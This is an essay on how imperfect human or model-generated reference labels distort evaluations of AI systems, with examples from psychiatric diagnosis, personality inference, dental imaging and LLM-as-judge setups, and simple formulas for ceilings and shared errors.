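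Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim in language processing research that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on machine performance. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cited any evidence. A professional literature search service could not find a source either. The service then reviewed about 100 papers that reported both human agreement and machine performance, and found six in which at least one system scored higher than the annotators' agreement. These papers covered 20 such systems, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting deception in recordings of trials and spotting misplaced stress in learners' German. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

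Some of these comparisons are inexact. Most compare a system's F1 score with an agreement figure that may be a kappa. F1 combines the share of a system's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. It is equivalent to kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark a few phrases in a long text. The references also differed in quality. In a competition on clinical notes from the Mayo Clinic, an adjudicator settled the final labels. Many systems equalled or exceeded the agreement between the two annotators, but only a few exceeded the agreement between annotators and adjudicator, which is the fairer benchmark when the adjudicated labels are the reference.

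Even so, the examples refute a universal claim that nobody had supported with evidence. They don't show that systems often beat human agreement. When Boguslav and Cohen added systems that had fallen short of it, the median score was 0.64, well below the median agreement of 0.75.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to find out when a model agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other. In the simplest simulation, each item had a number x drawn from a bell curve, and two annotators independently labelled it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator. On 100 new items, averaged over 100 runs, kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

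The model did better because it always gave the likelier label. Learning from 1,000 noisy labels had averaged out most of the annotators' random slips. At x = 1, each annotator says "positive" 73% of the time, so two annotators agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A model that always says "positive" agrees with either annotator 73% of the time.

The simulated items had no correct answer apart from the annotators' own tendencies. The result shows that a model can predict annotators better than they predict each other. However, a model could do this while repeating a misconception that all the annotators share.

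Richie and colleagues then made the task more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "positive", made their answers more or less consistent, hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used, and in some runs added noise to the model's own answers. The model scored higher than inter-annotator agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also scored higher in the case Richie and colleagues considered realistic, where the annotators' kappa was 0.61 and the hidden variable had a small effect.

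In all eight combinations where the model fell short, it lacked the second variable, and in seven its answers were also noisy. The researchers chose the range of settings so that both outcomes would occur, so the model's 46 wins in 54 combinations can't be used to estimate how often real models win. But both causes of failure are common in practice. A language model that reads a transcript cannot see a patient's restlessness or hear a flat voice, and its answers may change with the wording of the prompt.

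### Psychiatric diagnosis

In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians' diagnoses of major depression agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. Suppose clinicians' errors are independent and clinicians diagnose depression as often as it occurs. Then kappa equals the correlation between diagnoses coded as 0 and 1, and the attenuation formula applies. Under these assumptions, a perfect diagnostician would reach a kappa of √0.28, or about 0.53, against one clinician.

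If 30% of a clinic's patients are depressed, that perfect diagnostician would match the clinician on about 80% of patients and seem to miss a third of the depressed ones. A model exactly as good as the clinicians would match the clinician on about 70%. A better reference raises the ceiling a good deal. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 46 studies of standardised interviews, which found a pooled test-retest kappa of 0.69, although results varied greatly between studies. The corresponding ceiling is 0.83.

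The square root is exact only if clinicians' error rate is the same for every depressed patient and the same for every patient without depression. When their judgments on some cases are nearly random, the best possible kappa is lower than the square root. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, where the annotators were much less consistent on some items than on others, the square root of the annotators' kappa is 0.40, but the model reached only about 0.35.

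Shared errors make the formula too generous in another way. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases, choosing from 30 disorders. Two doctors given the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and doctors chose the diagnosis the researchers had set in advance 66% of the time. A diagnostician who always gave the researchers' diagnosis would therefore match a randomly chosen doctor more often than another doctor would.

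But with so many options, independent errors would rarely coincide, so 55% agreement would imply that each doctor is right about 74% of the time (√0.55). The actual figure was 66%, partly because doctors made the same mistakes. On one schizophrenia case, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37% schizophrenia. If the researchers were right about that case, a model that gave the more common, wrong diagnosis would outscore one that gave the correct diagnosis. The formulas in this section don't allow for shared errors, which need separate treatment.

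These ceilings change how we should read published results for language models. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview 303 people by chat and compared its assessments with the diagnoses that participants said clinicians had given them. For major depression, they report a kappa of 0.54. That is almost exactly the ceiling of 0.53, but it does not by itself show that GPT-4 diagnosed depression almost perfectly and that clinicians' errors lowered its score.

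The paper's other figures rule this out. It gives a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.45, and 193 of the 303 participants reported a diagnosis of depression, which together imply a kappa of about 0.19. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the paper reports a kappa of 0.89, but the same calculation gives about 0.55. The ceiling of 0.53 also may not apply, because the reference was people's memory of a diagnosis, and many of them had probably seen a clinician more than once.

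A larger study leaves the ceiling unknown. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres. Its answer matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.82, which measures agreement between the psychiatrists who graded GPT-4's answers against the discharge diagnosis. It does not measure whether a second hospital team would have reached the same diagnosis.

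How close GPT-4 came to the best possible score depends on the missing figure. If two teams would agree on 80% of these patients, a perfect model would match one team on about 89%, and GPT-4 fell well short of that. If they would agree on only 55%, the ceiling would be at most 74%, and GPT-4 was close to it. The 80% figure seems more plausible to the extent that the discharge diagnosis drew on a whole hospital stay and a senior physician had confirmed it. GPT-4 saw only what a psychiatrist wrote at admission, so part of its shortfall may come from missing information, as in the simulations.

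*Ask Before You Diagnose* supports a firmer conclusion because two psychiatrists independently diagnosed all 1,048 cases from the same anonymised notes that the models received. When both thought a note contained enough information, they gave the same detailed diagnostic code 79.9% of the time, the same broader category 81.0% and the same main group of disorders 89.5%. If their errors were independent and rarely coincided, each chose the right broader category about 90% of the time, and a perfect model would match each of them at that rate. It would probably match the benchmark's labels more often, since a senior psychiatrist settled the disagreements.

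The models scored far below the ceiling suggested by the psychiatrists' agreement. Their accuracy was around 75% for the diagnoses they handled best, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and below 10% for the worst. Both psychiatrists came from the same institutional setting, so shared habits may have inflated their agreement, and the real ceiling may be lower. But the labels would have to be extremely poor to explain the lowest scores.

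The ceiling also differs between diagnoses. When one psychiatrist diagnosed a moderate episode of recurrent depression, the other did so about 96% of the time, compared with about 54% for unspecified acute psychotic disorder. These percentages are calculated from the overlap the paper reports between the two psychiatrists' lists of cases (92.4% and 36.7%), assuming both used each diagnosis equally often. The models were also less accurate on the cases where the psychiatrists had disagreed. Noisier labels and harder cases would both produce that pattern, so the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

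## When model and questionnaire measure different things

A model can score badly against a reference because the two measure different things, and correcting for random error won't reveal this. In personality inference, for example, researchers usually compare a computer's guesses about people's traits with those people's own answers to a questionnaire. A good questionnaire is repeatable enough that a perfect model should correlate with it at about 0.9, but language models that read people's Facebook posts reach only about 0.3.

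### Computers against friends

The best-known early study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), predates language models. It used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question self-report personality test. Its statistical model predicted the test scores from the Facebook pages people had "liked". For people who were not in the training data, the predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by the participants' Facebook friends.

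The computer had an advantage because, unlike the friends, it had learned from thousands of self-reports how people who like certain pages tend to answer the questionnaire. The result shows that the computer was better at predicting questionnaire answers, which is not quite the same as judging people more accurately.

Youyou and colleagues therefore also compared how well the judgments predicted outside outcomes, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments did better than the friends', and on some outcomes they did better than the self-reports. A noisier copy of the self-report would predict every outcome less well than the original, so the computer's scores must have contained information that the questionnaire missed. That information was not necessarily about personality, since liking a political party's page is good evidence of someone's politics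 but perhaps weak evidence of their traits.

### How much of the gap is noise

Language models can rate personality without any training on questionnaire answers. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 adults, in batches of 20, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. They averaged the ratings over batches and over three runs. Correlations with a 100-question self-report ranged from 0.22 to 0.33, with averages of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4.

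The highest correlation, 0.33, was GPT-4's for openness. If the questionnaire has a retest reliability of 0.80, dividing 0.33 by the square root of 0.80 corrects for its noise and gives about 0.37. GPT-4's openness ratings correlated at 0.73 from run to run, so an average of three runs has a reliability of about 0.89, and correcting for this noise too raises the correlation only to 0.39. Questionnaire noise could explain the whole gap between 0.33 and a perfect correlation only if the questionnaire's reliability were 0.33², or about 0.11. Even the least repeatable single question in the HEXACO inventory had a retest reliability of 0.39.

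Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, found even lower correlations among 1,214 Italian Facebook users. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o rate each person's posts from two separate years, with ten ratings for each year's posts. For extraversion, the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other, but the combined ratings correlated at only 0.23 with self-reports. The questionnaire had two questions per trait, and correcting for its unreliability raised the 0.23 to 0.27.

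The models' combined extraversion ratings from one year's posts correlated at 0.57 with those from the other year's, which implies a reliability of about 0.73 for the two-year average. After correcting for noise in both the ratings and the questionnaire, the correlation between them is still only about 0.32. The models were measuring something fairly stable about these people, but self-reported extraversion accounted for only about a tenth of its variance.

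Three main explanations could account for the rest of the gap. The posts may contain too little information about personality, or the model may read them poorly. Or the model may track how a person appears to others, while the questionnaire records how the person sees themselves.

### Too little information, or a poor reader

Some of the shortfall comes from the text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz in which 600 people chatted with GPT-4. The correlation with self-reports averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot was told to assess personality, and was lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The model was the same throughout, so the difference must come from what people revealed in the conversations.

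*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of assessment by conversation, supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short chats with each of 33 people, asking, for instance, about one important thing they had needed to get done that week, and a second model scored the transcripts. The scores' correlations with a 50-question self-report ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the extraversion correlation runs from about 0.30 to 0.77, so the study is weak evidence that chats work better than posts.

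The kind of text may matter more than the amount. Peters and Matz found that most correlations came close to their maximum well before the model had read all 200 updates. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues gave seven language models people's spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries (*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, 2026). The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least about as well as other people's ratings usually do. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.415 for the streams of thought.

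Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini's ratings correlated with self-reports at only −0.09 to 0.16. The interviewers asked mostly about particular experiences, such as coping with firefighting, so people's answers may have reflected those experiences more than their traits.

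But the same interviews also suggest that the model read them poorly. Zhu and colleagues trained a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 80% of the interviews together with the self-reports. On the remaining people, its predictions of conscientiousness had correlations of 0.69 and 0.72 in two training runs, compared with 0.16 for the untrained GPT-5 mini. Taken at face value, these results mean that the transcripts held plenty of information about self-reported conscientiousness that the untrained model failed to use.

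A trained model could also do well by recognising which study a transcript came from and predicting that group's average score. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the questions differed between studies. A simpler method reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people and did no better with 414, as we might expect if the useful signal were as coarse as which study a person was in. Correlations calculated within each group would show whether this explanation is right.

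Wigler and colleagues tested how well models recognise personality in text written to express it. They used one model to turn 290 people's questionnaire results into character descriptions, and a second to write a life story as each character. A third model then scored the traits from the story alone, and its scores correlated at 0.75 with the original results. Recent models can therefore recognise traits that a text expresses clearly. However, people don't write status updates to illustrate their questionnaire scores, and a trait may be unusually easy for a model to recognise when another model has portrayed it.

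Training a model on self-reports usually improves its agreement with them. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement rose with the degree of customisation and was worst for untrained language models. But a trained model may have become better at judging people or only better at predicting how they describe themselves, and scores against self-reports can't distinguish between the two.

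### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers can separate these explanations by adding other measures of the same people. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below covers extraversion (E) and conscientiousness (C). Each trait has a self-report and ratings by acquaintances and by a model that has read the person's posts. The diagonal shows each measure's reliability.

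| | Self E | Self C | Others E | Others C | Model E | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self E | 0.85 | | | | | |
| Self C | 0.20 | 0.85 | | | | |
| Others E | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | | | |
| Others C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | | |
| Model E | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Model C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Campbell and Fiske's approach applies three tests to the correlations between different measures of one trait:

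1. They should be clearly above zero.
2. They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

The model in the table agrees much better with acquaintances (0.50 and 0.45) than with self-reports (0.30 and 0.15), which supports the idea that it tracks reputation. If the posts contained little information about personality, or the model interpreted them badly, its agreement with acquaintances should be low too. An evaluator who found low agreement with both acquaintances and self-reports could test whether the posts or the model was at fault by giving the same posts to a better reader or giving the model richer text.

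However, the model fails the third test. Its ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.60 with each other, which is higher than any of its correlations with other measures. It may be giving likeable writers high marks for everything.

Matšenas and colleagues found a hint of this problem in real data. When they grouped their measures by similarity, the conscientiousness scores from the chats were closest to extraversion scores, not to the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores.

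High correlations between traits may also arise because a model's answers contain less random error than people's. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to a 20-question Big Five test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. In Gemini 2.5's predictions, the correlations between scales were about 1.42 times as strong as in the human data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the random error in people's answers. That would explain the difference if the human scales had an average reliability of about 0.70, since 1/0.70 is 1.43. But a model that exaggerates how closely traits go together would produce the same pattern.

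The first test is the easiest to pass. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies all three tests to language models playing the personalities of simulated users. Of 360 comparisons, 99% passed the first test, 79% the second and 71% the third. Reporting only that a model's scores correlate significantly with the right trait therefore shows little.

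Peters and Matz had part of such a matrix, because Facebook friends had rated 68 of their users. On average, the friends' ratings correlated at 0.30 with self-reports and 0.28 with GPT-4's ratings, while GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.31 with self-reports in the full sample. The friends had answered only ten questions, so their ratings were probably noisier than the self-reports. If the reliabilities were 0.60 for friends and 0.80 for self-reports, GPT-4's corrected correlations would be about 0.36 with friends and 0.35 with self-reports. These averages don't suggest that GPT-4's ratings reflected reputation in particular. Conscientiousness was an exception, because the models' and friends' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the self-reports. With 68 people, one exception among five traits could easily be chance.

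Even strong agreement with friends would be ambiguous if the friends had read the same posts as the model. Acquaintances who know the person from somewhere else, such as work, make a better comparison.

Observed behaviour is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's overall opinion of the person. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which observers rated people's personalities after seeing only their offices, while separate coders recorded features such as neatness. Conscientiousness was related to neatness. Suppose someone reports being well organised, but the model and several colleagues rate them as careless. A record of missed deadlines would support their ratings. If the person had met nearly every deadline, the self-report would look more accurate, and the model and colleagues would seem to share a false impression.

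### Should self-report be the standard?

The case for self-report is that people know things about themselves that nobody else can observe. They have seen their own behaviour at home, at work and when alone, and they know about worries they have never mentioned. Marengo and colleagues cite a theory that outsiders are best at judging highly visible traits. Their results fit the theory, since the two models agreed best on extraversion and least on neuroticism. A mismatch with the self-report on neuroticism is therefore more likely to be the model's error.

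The case against the questionnaire is that people may be poor judges of how they compare with others. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) describes the reference-group effect, in which an introvert who is the most outgoing of their introverted friends may report being an extravert. Retesting does not reveal this error because it is stable, and it can hide real patterns. The Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All* reports that decades of questionnaire studies had found no evidence that friends and couples have similar personalities, but that researchers did find similarity when they inferred traits from Facebook activity. A model that applies one rule to everyone does not compare each person with their friends. However, friends also pick up each other's interests and vocabulary, which could make their inferred traits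 look more alike than their actual traits are.

Some researchers treat the gap between the two measures as informative. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* compares people's self-reports with the personality inferred from their Likes and posts, and treats a closer match as a sign of authenticity. If the mismatch were only random error, it should be unrelated to well-being. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a cheerful person may give more positive answers about both their traits and their well-being.

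Asking people which profile describes them better does not resolve the dispute, because their answers are self-reports too. Someone with a mistaken view of themselves would give an accurate profile a lower rating. In the study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire-based profiles similarly, averaging about 4 out of 5. The researchers acknowledge that validating the chat-based method against a questionnaire is circular.

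The right standard for scoring a model depends on its use. A therapist who wants to know how a patient sees themselves should score the model against self-reports. An employer who wants to know how colleagues will find an applicant needs colleagues' ratings, and one who wants to know whether the applicant will meet deadlines needs records of whether people met deadlines. A correlation of 0.33 with self-reports would make a model nearly useless to the therapist, but neither employer could learn much from it about whether the model works.

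## When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

The ceilings calculated earlier hold only if the reference's errors are unrelated to the model's. When both tend to be wrong on the same items, agreement overstates the model's accuracy, and a flawed model can outscore a perfect one.

### How shared errors raise agreement

Suppose a reference is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items and a model is wrong on 50. They disagree only on items that exactly one of them gets wrong. If they share s errors, they disagree on (100 − s) + (50 − s) = 150 − 2s items and agree on the other 850 + 2s.

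| Model | Errors shared with the reference | Items matching the reference | Items truly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 50, errors independent | 5 | 860 | 950 |
| Wrong on 50, all among the reference's errors | 50 | 950 | 950 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

Independent noise shrinks the gaps between models but usually leaves the better one ahead, while shared errors can put the worse one ahead. In the table, the copy has the highest score and the lowest true accuracy.

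Most real cases lie between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

share of items both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, with each item coded 1 for wrong and 0 for right. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of items if the errors are independent. That share can reach 5%, at a correlation of about 0.69. A correlation of 0.25 would give about 21 shared errors in 1,000 items and 893 matches, nearly as many as a perfect model would get.

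An evaluator who doesn't know how correlated the model's errors are with the reference's can still put limits on the model's accuracy. When the two agree on a yes-or-no item, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which they disagree. If a model matches a 90%-accurate reference on 95% of items, its true accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

A score well above 90% against that reference is also a warning sign, since even a perfect model would score only 90%. But the evaluator may have estimated the 90% from how often two raters agree. If those raters share errors, the estimate is too high and the warning may never appear.

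### Learning from the same raters

Training on human labels can produce the third row of the table. Suppose raters always mistake a certain kind of sarcasm for a personal attack, which makes them all wrong on the same 50 of 1,000 comments. Each rater also mislabels 50 others at random. A model that trains on thousands of their labels averages out the random errors, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, but it learns the mistake about sarcasm. It is right on 950 comments and matches any one rater on 950, while a perfect model matches that rater on only 900. If the test labels come from the same raters, the evaluator will rank the model that learned their mistake above the perfect one.

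*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined this kind of problem in ratings of classroom teaching, where even expert raters had very low reliability. The study compared human ratings with those of GPT models and encoders, which are language models that researchers usually train on labelled examples instead of prompting. On standard metrics, the encoders achieved the best results yet on every rating task, and some looked "super-human", but agreement between experts is an easy benchmark to beat when it is so low.

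Hardy got different results with methods that allow for unreliable labels. The models had picked up spurious correlations, and both the models and the human raters showed racial biases that were not random. When a model's bias runs in the same direction as the raters', it raises the model's score on standard agreement measures. Hardy also estimated that adding GPT ratings to a process with humans in the loop would make the ratings worse. The encoders did better, and on some tasks they could have cut the cost of human rating by 80% while also reducing bias. The analysis therefore separated the tasks on which the encoders were useful from those on which they scored well without being useful.

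### Judging from the same evidence

A model can share a rater's errors without training on that rater's labels if both judge from the same incomplete evidence. For example, dental X-rays often fail to show apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. When researchers examined cadaver jaws under a microscope, they found that a single digital X-ray had shown only 27% of the diseased sites, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, had shown 89%. X-rays are especially likely to miss small lesions. In one simulation, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible below 1 mm at the incisors and below 3 mm at the molars. No dentist can label such a lesion from the X-ray, so a model that also misses it will be scored as correct when the dentist's labels are the reference.

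Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, checked where the labels came from in 44 studies of AI for this task. In 33 studies, people had labelled the same image that the model received. In two more, the labels drew on both the image and other information, and in one the source was unclear. Only eight studies had a reference independent of the image, and two of those used the later outcome of treatment, which tests prognosis more than detection. None of the 11 studies that gave the model a cone-beam scan had labels independent of that scan. The reviewers didn't follow a registered protocol, and no second person repeated their screening, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

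They also worked out what a typical published figure could mean. In their example, a dentist reading X-rays detects 27 of 100 diseased teeth. A model with a reported sensitivity of 90% against that dentist flags about 24 of the 27. If its specificity is 98% and it treats the 73 missed teeth like any others the dentist called healthy, it flags one or two of them. In total, the model finds about 26 of the 100 diseased teeth.

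This scenario assumes that the model imitates its reference, so it can't be used to correct published results. A model that notices signs dentists overlook would find more than 26. If the errors were independent, the bias would reverse, and the reported sensitivity would be lower than the true one. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that a study with labels from the same image cannot show which case applies, because nobody in it observes the lesions that the dentist missed.

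One commercial system's sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% against specialists reading cone-beam scans without seeing the X-rays. Clinicians reached 65.3% in the second study. The system's lower result there is consistent with it making the same mistakes as the people reading the X-rays. But the first study covered only 60 teeth, and the two studies had different patients and designs, so the change of reference may not explain the whole drop.

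Labels from the same image are adequate for a narrower claim. If a developer says only that the model finds the dark areas that experts would mark on an X-ray, experts' marks on that X-ray are the right reference. The error is describing agreement with those marks as detection of disease.

### Circular references

A reference is circular when the model's own output helps to set it. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study in their set that described doing this, but it has happened elsewhere. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study of the same name that compared commercial AI software with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. The study classed each finding as normal or abnormal by the median opinion of the radiologists who had read the case (fewer than six on average) and the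 AI.

In a hypothetical study, four radiologists, each independently right 80% of the time, vote with an AI on every finding, and the majority becomes the reference. The radiologists split two against two on about 15% of findings. The AI's vote decides those findings, so it is always scored as correct on them. An AI that answered by tossing a coin would score about 58% instead of 50%.

The radiologists' votes counted in the real study too, so the method probably also inflated their scores, and it isn't clear whom it favoured. The absolute accuracies are harder to defend. As Joslyn and colleagues note, 84% of the findings were normal by this reference, so a reader who called everything normal would have been 84% accurate. The AI's vote also helped decide which cases counted as ambiguous. If the AI misread a straightforward X-ray, its vote could move that X-ray towards the "ambiguous" group,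 where mistakes look more forgivable.

A model can also influence the reference through the people who set it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, a researcher set the final scores after reviewing 12 experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's commentary. The experts had first rated every video without seeing the AI's scores, and the study also compares the AI with an average of those blind ratings, leaving out the highest and lowest for each item. If the AI agreed much better with the final scores than with the blind average, its commentary might have swayed the researcher. The gap would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove influence, because the experts' discussion could also have caused it by improving the final scores.

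### Shared errors between AI models

Evaluators now often use one model to score another, or treat an answer that several models agree on as correct. Both practices work best when models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

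Models share habits, such as avoiding the last option, that make them choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) accounted for these habits in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They gave three models 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they compared choices from different questions, the matches fell to 26% to 27%. Shuffling preserves each model's general habits, so those habits cannot explain the difference.

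Errors in the answer key can explain part of the effect. If the key is wrong and both models are right, they appear to share a mistake. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same option and the key gave another. They treated these only as candidates for human review. But faulty keys probably don't explain most of the effect. If a fifth of the apparent joint errors in the first collection studied by Kim and colleagues were really correct answers, the models would still have chosen the same wrong option on half of the rest.

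Shared errors distort scores when one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for another. A model gains a point whenever it repeats the judge's wrong answer and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. This tends to help weaker models and hurt stronger ones. As this predicts, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Some judges inflated scores especially for models from their own company.

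Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models assess the same factual claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so a more independent partner doesn't help if it makes more mistakes.

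Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models from different companies made some of the same mistakes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as their general preferences for certain answer letters would produce. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance.

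Larger panels have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

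In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, a follow-up to the classroom study, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 leading language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more closely with one another than with those of trained experts. The models also distinguished less between aspects of teaching, as if each were applying one general idea of a good lesson. The experts had watched the lessons on video, which may explain some of the gap between their ratings and the models'. But combining the models' ratings made them even less consistent with how much the students went on to learn, so an evaluator who took the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

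Agreement is more trustworthy when wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often a panel of models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The rate was 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the test's ten-option format, which makes wrong answers coincide. The format can't be the whole reason, since GPQA has only four options and a lower rate. Shared misconceptions and faulty answer keys are also plausible causes.

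### Unanimous and wrong in medicine

Repeating a question to one model is a weaker check than asking several models, because every answer comes from the same training. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer such errors, but checking whether its answers agree still couldn't reveal the remaining ones.

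Wang and colleagues then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is therefore a useful but limited sign of error, because most wrong answers stayed the same and right answers far outnumber wrong ones. At rates in the middle of those ranges, about 20 wrong answers and 28 right ones would change across the 746 MedQA questions.

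### Designs that reveal shared errors

The most direct remedy is a reference based on evidence the model did not have, such as a cone-beam scan when the model saw an ordinary X-ray. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that researchers can scan only a subsample, chosen by a known rule, and correct the results statistically. The new reference can have errors as long as they fall on different cases from the model's errors. Cone-beam scans only partly meet that condition, because they also miss the smallest lesions.

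Evaluators should also check items on which the model and the reference agree. Many would review only the disagreements. In the third row of the opening table, the reference is wrong on all 50 disagreements. Correcting those labels would raise the model's score to 1,000 out of 1,000, although it is still wrong on 50 other items. One in 19 of the 950 agreements is a shared error, so checking a random sample of 55 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reviewers need better evidence than the original raters had, or different training. Otherwise, they may repeat the raters' mistakes.

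People who will see the model's output before they settle the reference should record their own judgments first, as the *EduPanel* experts did. *EduPanel* also replaced some of the AI's scores with deliberate errors before showing them to the experts. Experts who accept many planted errors are probably accepting the model's real ones too.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no reference. The check presents two models separately with a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check finds those six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model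 accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so finding these errors takes evidence from outside the models.

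## Improving the reference by panels, adjudication and audits

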